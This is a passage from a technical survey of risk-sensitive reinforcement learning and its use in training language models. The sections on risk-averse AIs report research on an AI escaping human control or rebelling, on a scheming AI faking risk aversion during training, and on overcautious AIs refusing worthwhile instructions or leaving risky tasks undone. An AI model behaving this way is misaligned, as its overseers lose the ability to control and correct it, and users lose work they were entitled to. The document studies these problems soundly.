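The score is flat between targets of 1 and 2 before it rises, so a search that only follows the slope could stop too early. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead search a grid of targets and show that a fine enough grid gets within any chosen margin of the best CVaR. The designer has to know roughly what range to search. Only the last column depends on the level $\alpha$, so the same policies and shortfalls can be used for every level. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the best target is 1 and the agent always takes the sure 1. At $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR is the mean, the best target is 5 and the agent always gambles.

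This method is consistent with CVaR's failure of independence. As in the earlier reversals, the violation comes only from the choice of target, here made in the outer search. If the coin in the example paid 0 on both sides, the best target would fall from 3 to 1 and the agent would no longer gamble. With the target fixed, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the average shortfall is linear in the probability of each action, so randomising cannot reduce it and backward induction is exact. Ávila Pires and colleagues list CVaR itself among the objectives that their planner cannot optimise directly, although it can solve the problem for each target.

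Similar searches work for other measures, including the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes how later work extended the method to general utilities and to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. EVaR is easier to optimise because it is a maximum over exponential certainty equivalents, each of which has its own Bellman equation. Without discounting, an agent that optimises EVaR can therefore ignore the running total, even though EVaR also violates independence.

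Even so, remembering the total can take a lot of computation. Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2011 that finding the policy with the highest mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard. For example, suppose an agent flips a coin and heads gives a fixed reward of $T$. On tails, the agent takes or skips each reward in a list. The variance can be zero only if the rewards it takes add up to exactly $T$, and deciding whether such a selection exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. A table of running totals solves it quickly when the rewards are small whole numbers, but each extra digit in the rewards makes the table about ten times longer. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also showed that some versions of the variance problem remain hard even when the numbers are small.

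### An error in planning by risk level

The running total can take any value, so many researchers preferred to track a number between 0 and 1. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion in which the agent carries a changing risk level $\alpha$ from state to state. For a fixed policy, the idea rests on a correct formula. If the first state is $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\zeta \sum_i \zeta_i\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_i/p_i}(X \mid i).$$

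An imagined opponent replaces each $p_i$ with a new probability $\zeta_i$ of at most $p_i/\alpha$. The risk level in state $i$ is then $\alpha\zeta_i/p_i$.

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action in each state for each risk level. This moves the agent's maximum inside the opponent's minimum, and Hau and colleagues showed that this swap is not valid in general. The real agent must commit to a policy before the opponent picks the worst probabilities for it, but the recursion lets the agent choose afterwards.

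In their counterexample, two states are equally likely and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the first state, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. The second state pays 10. The worst half of cases averages 0 with the sure 0 and −14 with the gamble, so the best possible CVaR is 0.

Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the opponent gives the first state. If the agent takes the sure 0, the result is $10 - 10\zeta$, so the opponent would choose $\zeta = 1$, which gives 0. In the recursion, however, the agent would respond to $\zeta = 1$ by switching to the gamble, which then gives 40. The opponent does best with $\zeta = 0.6$, where both actions give 4. The recursion therefore returns a CVaR of 4, which no policy achieves. A finer grid of risk levels does not fix the error, because rounding does not cause it.

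Hau and colleagues found that this error invalidates published claims of optimality for several algorithms and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* relies on the same recursion. A similar formula for EVaR can overestimate the value of even a fixed policy. VaR has a valid recursion because its formula uses a maximum over $\zeta$, and the order of two maxima can be swapped. Methods based on the running total are unaffected for the same reason.

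Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the recursion's value for a deterministic policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and that it is too high when the risk levels along a history cannot be made consistent. In a version of the counterexample with a third action, the recursion's policy takes the second action in the first state whenever the agent's risk level is at most 0.5. The agent arrives with a level of 0.5, so it takes that action. But the worst half of cases then all come from that state, so the correct level there is 1, at which the policy would have chosen a different action. The best choice for $\alpha = 0.5$ is the third action.

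The recursion was also supposed to produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting level. Godbout and Durand prove that such a policy need not exist. In the same problem, the best actions for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are the second, third and first, respectively. Yet in all three cases the agent reaches the state with a risk level of 0.5, so a policy that depends only on the state and the level cannot choose correctly each time. They advise training for particular risk levels, as they say running-total methods do. But the inner problem in those methods does not involve $\alpha$, so the table of targets above gives the best policy at any level.

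### Nested risk measures

A designer can instead choose an objective that suits backward planning. In 2010 Andrzej Ruszczyński set out a general theory of such objectives in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*. Like the nested exponential measure described earlier, they apply a risk measure $\rho$ again at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \rho\bigl(r + V(s')\bigr).$$

Later choices affect earlier ones only through $V(s')$, and raising that value never makes an earlier state worse. The agent therefore has no reason to abandon its plan and does not need to keep a running total of its rewards.

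The drawback is that the agent no longer optimises the CVaR of its total. In the coin example, under nested CVaR over the worst half, the second choice is worth 1 and the agent takes the sure 1 both times. Its total is then 1 or 3, so this plan is worth 1. The plan with a CVaR of 1.5 is worth 0 under the nested measure, because its gamble is worth 0.

The timing of risk also matters, as it did under the nested exponential measure. Suppose an agent receives nothing with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise. If a single draw decides the result, the CVaR is 2, the average over the worst half of cases. The same probabilities arise if a first coin pays 4 on heads, and tails leads to a second coin that pays 0 or 4. Nested CVaR values the second coin at 0, and it then values the whole gamble at 0 because tails is the worst half of the first coin's outcomes.

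Caution can build up quickly over many steps. If each of a hundred steps pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip, each step and the whole series are worth 0 under nested CVaR, while the ordinary CVaR of the total is about 46. An agent with the nested objective would swap the whole series for any guaranteed positive amount.

Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than the CVaR of the total. Suppose a fair coin leads to either a sure 0 or a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. If CVaR averages the worst half of outcomes, the gamble alone has a CVaR of 6. The worst half of the first step is then the sure 0, so the nested value is 0. But the worst half of all final outcomes includes the −10, so the CVaR of the total is −1. A designer who needs a guarantee about whole episodes therefore cannot rely on the nested value alone.

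### Learning from sampled episodes

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from experience. Many distributional methods estimate the quantiles of the future return in each state and pick the action with the highest CVaR or other distorted mean. Marthe and colleagues' theorem shows that this cannot guarantee the best policy for that measure. In the coin example, such an agent takes the sure 1 both times. Marthe and colleagues note, however, that these methods have sometimes produced higher average returns and faster learning in experiments, perhaps because the changed objective leads the agent to explore differently.

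Lim and Malik's 2022 method tracks the running total when choosing actions but learns distributions for states that don't include it. They showed, according to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), that the right policy can be recovered from such distributions if some CVaR-optimal policy needs no memory. The coin example does not meet this condition, since every policy that ignores the coin's payment has a CVaR of 1.

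Adding the running total throughout removes this restriction but makes the learning signal sparse. In Bäuerle and Ott's version of the problem, the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, when it is penalized for the shortfall. It must work out which of its actions caused the penalty. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) addresses this by spreading the signal over the episode.

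Policy-gradient methods instead adjust a policy's parameters directly, using a batch of sampled episodes to estimate which changes would raise its score. For CVaR, the usual method keeps only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch and tries to raise the average return of those episodes. As *Return Capping* (2025) points out, this wastes most of the batch when $\alpha$ is small, including the best episodes, from which the agent might have learned most.

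In some tasks, this stops learning altogether. Greenberg and colleagues call the problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose an agent in a maze either reaches the goal or gets the same low return for failing. If the worst part of the batch contains only failures, all the episodes the agent learns from have the same return, so the estimated gradient is zero and the policy does not change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping this falls exponentially with the gap between the failure rate and $\alpha$. With batches of 100 episodes and $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent that fails 60 per cent of the time has about a 1.7 per cent chance per batch of seeing a success in the worst half. At a failure rate of 70 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

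Greenberg and colleagues start training with a larger $\alpha$ and lower it gradually, so that successes count early. They also sample dangerous conditions more often than they naturally occur, so the agent has more bad episodes to learn from. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy, which can learn from every episode, with an adjustable one. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* argues that this mainly helps when a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one would act alike in most states. Its method adds an estimate of how changes to the policy would move the quantiles of the return.

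*Return Capping* keeps every episode but cuts returns above a threshold down to the threshold. This is closely related to Bäuerle and Ott's inner problem, because

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(X, z)\bigr] = z - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z - X, 0)\bigr].$$

For a fixed cap $z$, raising the average capped return is therefore the same as reducing the average shortfall. In the coin example with a cap of 3, the best plan has an average capped return of 2.25, while always taking the sure 1 and always gambling each average 2. The cap has to be close to the best target, which the agent must estimate as it learns. The policy also needs the running total as an input so that it can gamble only after a 0.

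## Risk attitudes and several rewards in language models

Developers train language models with policy-gradient methods too, treating each answer as an episode. The model is the policy. It writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a reward $r$ then scores the answer. The reward may come from an automatic check or from a second model trained to predict human preferences. The usual objective, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write it in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, is

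$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is relative entropy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The penalty already breaks independence. Suppose two answers earn the same reward and the original model gives each half the time. A model that always gives the same one of these answers incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 2$, while a model that picks between them with equal probability incurs none. The objective therefore ranks random choice above always giving either answer. The violation shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, and at $\beta = 0$ only the expected reward remains.

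### Adding up several rewards

A developer may want answers that are correct, short and in the right format, with a reward for each. Adding the rewards with fixed weights preserves the independence axiom, because the weighted sum is a single reward. The weights are hard to choose when the rewards have different scales, since with equal weights a reward that ranges from 0 to 100 dominates the sum when the other ranges from 0 to 1.

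Many developers rescale rewards during training. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When each answer receives several rewards, adding them before rescaling can lose information. Suppose there are two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1 after rescaling. Totals of 0 and 2 also become −1 and 1, although the better answer now meets both criteria instead of one. Rescaling each reward separately and then adding gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second.

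Separate rescaling also changes the objective. If a fraction $p$ of answers earn a yes-or-no reward, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, and ignoring the algorithm's limits on each update, dividing by this number is equivalent to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. For two rewards with equal weights, the objective for each prompt is

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} + 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

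This is SER with a nonlinear $u$, so it breaks independence. A model that always earns the first reward and never the second scores 3.14, the same as one that earns each reward half the time. Mixing each evenly with a model that earns neither changes the scores to 1.57 and 2.09. Rescaling the rewards separately may still produce better models, but the weights no longer mean what they meant in the original sum.

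### Safety as a limit

Rewarding a model only for helpfulness can lead it to explain how to build a weapon, while adding a large penalty for harm can make it refuse harmless questions. Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate harm score, then maximises the average reward while keeping the average harm score below a limit. It enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier that it adjusts during training. Like other limits on averages, this one violates both independence and continuity. It also lets a model that is extra cautious on some prompts give harmful answers to others and still stay below the limit.

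With a positive $\beta$, the relative-entropy penalty gives each multiplier a single best policy, so Szepesvári's objection that even the right multiplier may leave several policies tied does not apply here. But Zhang, Li and colleagues report that Safe RLHF is complicated to run in practice and often produces answers that are harmless but unhelpful. Later methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. One of them, SACPO, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety.

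All these methods limit only the average cost, which gives little protection against rare disasters. Zhang, Li and colleagues' risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA) keeps SACPO's two stages but replaces the average with a nested risk measure, either CVaR or the exponential certainty equivalent. RSA treats the prompt and the answer so far as the state and each new token as an action, and it applies the risk measure at every token. The training loss is DPO's plus a term that measures, token by token, the risk of departing from the first-stage model. To avoid adjusting the safety multiplier, a practical version trains one model for helpfulness and another with a deliberately large multiplier, then averages their weights.

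RSA violates independence through the limit and, when it uses CVaR, also through the risk measure. Because the risk measure is nested, RSA also gives no direct guarantee about the worst fraction of whole answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues' proof that the two stages reach the constrained optimum has a gap, because it changes the strength of the relative-entropy penalty partway through.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs of answers and tested it on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another language model judged the results. RSA achieved better combinations of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF, SACPO and Ra-DPO, a risk-averse method with a single objective. But 83 prompts are too few to detect rare failures reliably. Even if a model answered all of them safely, its true failure rate on such prompts could be over 3 per cent.

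In a second test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to flag the unsafe conversations in a set of records that included attempts to hijack an AI system.

| Method | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases left unflagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Ra-DPO with CVaR | 72.5% | 36.5% | 60.3% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA with exponential measure | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
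| RSA with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe cases that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. RSA has the highest scores, but a model that flagged every case would also beat SACPO. The percentages fit a test set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe cases, on which such a model would have an F1 score of 65.1 per cent. The CVaR version's clearest gain is fewer false alarms, though it still flags half of the safe cases. Neither the F1 score nor the false-alarm rate measures how severe the remaining failures are, which is what a risk measure is supposed to control.

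### Training on the worst cases

Other methods apply CVaR once to the whole reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the policy-gradient method that learns from the worst part of each batch. The resulting model had a higher average reward on the least favourable prompts than ordinary RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and the other baselines. Like other CVaR objectives, this one violates the independence axiom.

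The tail here consists largely of difficult prompts, such as the opening of an abusive comment that the model must continue. A developer who cares about those prompts could instead give them a larger fixed weight, which would satisfy the independence axiom. With CVaR, the developer doesn't have to identify them in advance, and training shifts its emphasis to other prompts as the model improves.

A model trained this way has a fixed level of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives the model the desired risk level as an input, so a user can change it without retraining, including to levels absent from training. The paper also describes Prompt Risk Control, which leaves the model unchanged and selects among prompts using statistical upper bounds on their average loss or CVaR.

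### Rewarding the best of several attempts

In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can often identify a correct answer. A developer can then let the model try $k$ times and keep the best result, so only the best attempt matters:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(R_1, \dots, R_k)\bigr].$$

Scoring a model by the expected best reward over $k$ independent attempts follows Yaari's theory with $w(q) = 1 - (1-q)^k$. If a single attempt does at least as well as a given outcome with probability $q$, then $w(q)$ is the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts does. This $w$ is concave, so the agent is risk-seeking. With two attempts, an answer certain to be worth 0.7 scores 0.7, while an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.75. When each is mixed evenly with an answer worth 0, the first scores 0.525 and the second 0.4375, so the preference reverses and independence fails.

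The independence axiom holds again if the outcome is the whole set of attempts and its utility is the best reward in the set. The order reverses only if the mixing happens separately within each attempt. If one coin flip decides whether all the attempts fail, both scores halve and their order stays the same.

For a single prompt with pass-or-fail answers, the objective ranks models just as the success rate $p$ does. With more than one prompt, it can rank them differently from the average success rate. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each with probability 0.4. The first model has the better average, 0.5 against 0.4. With eight attempts per problem, the first model still solves half the problems, but the second solves 98 per cent of them on average.

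Training on this objective concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. A small rise in the success rate $p$ increases the score by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With $k = 8$, this multiplier is 3.8 when $p$ is 10 per cent and less than a millionth when $p$ is 90 per cent. The objective suits a search for proofs or algorithms, where a single success is enough and failures only use up computing time, but not medical advice, where the user sees one answer and cannot tell whether it was the best of eight.

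### The case for risk-averse AIs

The methods so far shape the quality of answers. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill and published by the research organisation Forethought, instead considers what an AI agent would do with its own money and computing power. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have. Such an AI would take a sure \$40 over an even chance of \$100 or nothing.

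They worry about an AI that develops goals its developers did not intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It may try to escape human control because it has nothing to lose. Paying it to cooperate would give it something to lose, but if it is risk-neutral and thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe, it will accept only an offer of more than half the universe.

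Thornley and MacAskill propose exponential utility,

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments. This satisfies independence, as every curved utility does. An even chance of the universe is then worth only about \$69 for certain. Suppose the AI thinks that humans would honour an offer with probability 51 per cent. It prefers the offer to a 50 per cent chance of the universe if the payment is about \$394, or roughly 10 cents a day at a 10 per cent discount rate. With a risk parameter 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be \$3.94 million, or about \$1,000 a day, which they think could still be worth paying for very capable AIs.

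Exponential utility has practical advantages over other curved utilities for this purpose. Because it is bounded above, no prize is large enough to outweigh every sure payment. The risk aversion it produces does not depend on wealth, so a rich AI is no more inclined to rebel, and a trainer can identify the right choice without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns. But too much risk aversion is dangerous. An AI about seven times as risk-averse would rather steal \$10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of \$394.

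The payments work only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. If it sees a 51 per cent chance of being paid and a 60 per cent chance of rebelling successfully, no offer can persuade it, because the upper bound on its utility that lets a small payment satisfy it also limits the value of a larger one. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit and intend the proposal for earlier AIs, which could help with safety research before stronger ones exist.

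Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion need not make an AI less useful to a company that wants it to take good gambles with the company's money. The AI is averse to risk in its own resources, and its pay can be designed to give it a different attitude to risk in the company's. Hedge funds do this with traders. For example, if a task earns a reward $R$ between 0 and 1, a payment of $-100\ln(1-R)$ dollars makes the AI's expected utility rise linearly with the expected reward. Even if a rich AI gets less utility from the next dollar, it need not work less hard for it, because these utilities describe only choices between gambles.

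Thornley and MacAskill's reply is weaker where the AI cares about outcomes in the world. If it applies the same utility function to human welfare, a tiny risk of disaster can outweigh any benefit. In their paperclip version, the AI gives up near-certain, unlimited gains to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units. Such an AI might refuse worthwhile instructions or take extreme steps to prevent a catastrophe. Payments help if the AI can use them to soften a catastrophe, but they admit this does not always work. They advise against combining exponential utility with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

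Another objection is that a clever AI would reason its way out of preferring a 51 per cent chance of \$394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference looks unwise, but they see no reason the AI would change it. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is immune to the usual money pumps, and they count this immunity as an advantage over rank-dependent utility. The argument from many bets also fails against exponential utility, so neither a long future nor many copies of itself gives the AI a reason to take more risks.

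These replies show that the preferences are consistent, but not that training will produce them. If an AI values each additional paperclip equally and each dollar buys the same number of paperclips, it has good reason to be risk-neutral about dollars. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change what such an AI ultimately values, because the AI would otherwise need false beliefs about money or make irrational choices, and either would hurt its performance elsewhere. A scheming AI could also fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill think training may instil risk aversion before an AI is capable of faking it, but they call such claims speculative.

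### From small gambles to enormous ones

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so any caution it learns from small gambles must carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) test whether it does. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on hypothetical gambles with prizes up to \$100, then offered it choices between a safe option labelled "Cooperate" and a riskier one with astronomical prizes. The stakes in training and testing differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude.

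| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options tie | about 70% |
| DPO on pairs of cautious and risk-neutral answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state | 39% |

Other sizes of Qwen and several Gemma and Llama models showed similar effects, although the paper's workshop abstract reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma. A separate reward model scored cautious reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6 per cent of pairs, so recognising a good answer was much easier than producing one.

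Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. A model that makes the safe choice in 70 per cent of situations would make it in all of ten independent opportunities to rebel only about 3 per cent of the time. The choices were also hypothetical, and the model had nothing to gain from either option.

In September 2026, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote short "constitutions" that contained the exponential utility function and first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then used a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt as the teacher for a copy without it. The training situations were open-ended and excluded the benchmark's format, which is menus with explicit probabilities.

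Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format of the test, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or requiring the model to act through a tool. On these versions, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained with Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues' methods. The comparison somewhat favours character training because it uses the best of twelve constitutions for each model. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

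Some of the results look like general timidity. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble where the two options should be about equally good. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues did not intend. Statements about what the model is like were more effective than rules for particular situations, and worked examples usually made the results worse.

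Part of the difficulty lies in the test. In one of its "medium-stakes" questions, the cautious option has a 14 per cent chance of losing \$70,000 and the other has a 22 per cent chance. Under the chosen utility function, a loss of that size outweighs everything else, so the correct answer is the option less likely to cause it. A model could pass such questions by always minimising the chance of the worst outcome, a strict priority that violates the continuity axiom. Only questions with smaller stakes can test whether the model has learned the intended trade-off.

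### How current models choose

Models without such training already have attitudes to risk, though these attitudes depend on how the question is asked. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between sure amounts and gambles almost exactly by expected value. Its fitted probability weights were close to the true probabilities, and its utility was close to linear in money.

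An agent that does not distort probabilities cannot make the Allais choices, so the fit is evidence against the Allais pattern in that model, though only indirect evidence because it comes from simple gambles. The model also strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance to an unknown one, which the theory of known probabilities does not cover. Its risk neutrality was not robust either, since it almost never gambled when prompted to act afraid.

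By contrast, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing between investments described by an average return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token and could not reason first, which may explain much of the difference. Their choices were mostly transitive, but adding a clearly inferior third investment changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. That condition concerns which other options are available and is distinct from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

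Older results also conflict. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued a 50% chance of \$100 at \$50, while people typically valued it at \$36. The model's valuations matched the expected value in nearly every gamble that didn't mix gains and losses. The gambles came from a famous 1992 paper, which the model may have seen in training. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) used new scenarios and found that models' willingness to take risks changed with the wording, much as people's does. The paper suggests that models pick up such biases from human language.

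Making the Allais choices would not prove that a model rejects independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's alternative explanation, that the agent cannot fully compare the options. Such an agent violates completeness, and its choices among options it cannot rank may follow any pattern.

A consistent ranking of outcomes is even weaker evidence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of the models' other choices. None of the options were gambles, so the choices don't test independence. The paper's title refers to a gap between such preferences and what the models do.

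Models can also fail to maximise an expected score even when they are told the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal earns nothing. A model should then answer only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models with such rules. Telling them the scores helped when the penalty for mistakes was large, but not when it was small and the model should have guessed. The models probably had difficulty combining their confidence with the scores, which is a failure of skill and need not reflect any preference about risk.

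### Whose attitude to risk

An AI agent that invests a user's savings or books their surgery takes risks that the user bears. The 2024 report *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, examines which attitude to risk should guide such an agent. Matching the user's attitude respects the user's choices, but a reckless user would then get a reckless agent, which could harm others and leave it unclear who is responsible. The report therefore also considers limiting the attitudes an agent may adopt.

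Matching a model's risk attitude to the user's is technically possible. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices came close to each target. Without such fine-tuning, the user gets whatever attitude the developer's training happened to produce. Buchanan and Foster also found that models from different companies would choose noticeably different portfolios from the same menu.

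A user's preferences may themselves violate independence. For example, someone who cares about the worst tenth of cases may approve a plan and then want a different one after learning more. An agent acting for this user must know whether to keep to the approved plan or ask again each time new information arrives. If it asks again, the user may end up worse off from changing their mind.

The developer and the user also face different lotteries. If an agent advises a million people to take independent gambles, each with an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2, the developer gets a nearly certain average gain, while about half the users lose. Expected value describes the developer's position well, but it is a poor guide to what any one user would accept.

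Developers could state the risk attitude they want in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Thornley and MacAskill propose adding risk aversion in resources to these documents. They loosely describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's published targets as following instructions within constraints. A general instruction to accept a worse average in return for less variance would be risky if a model took it literally, because an agent that penalizes variance heavily enough will refuse a gamble that can only leave it better off or unchanged. The instruction would also have to specify whose outcomes it covers, since an agent can reduce the variance of its own record by refusing difficult tasks and leaving the user to bear the risk.
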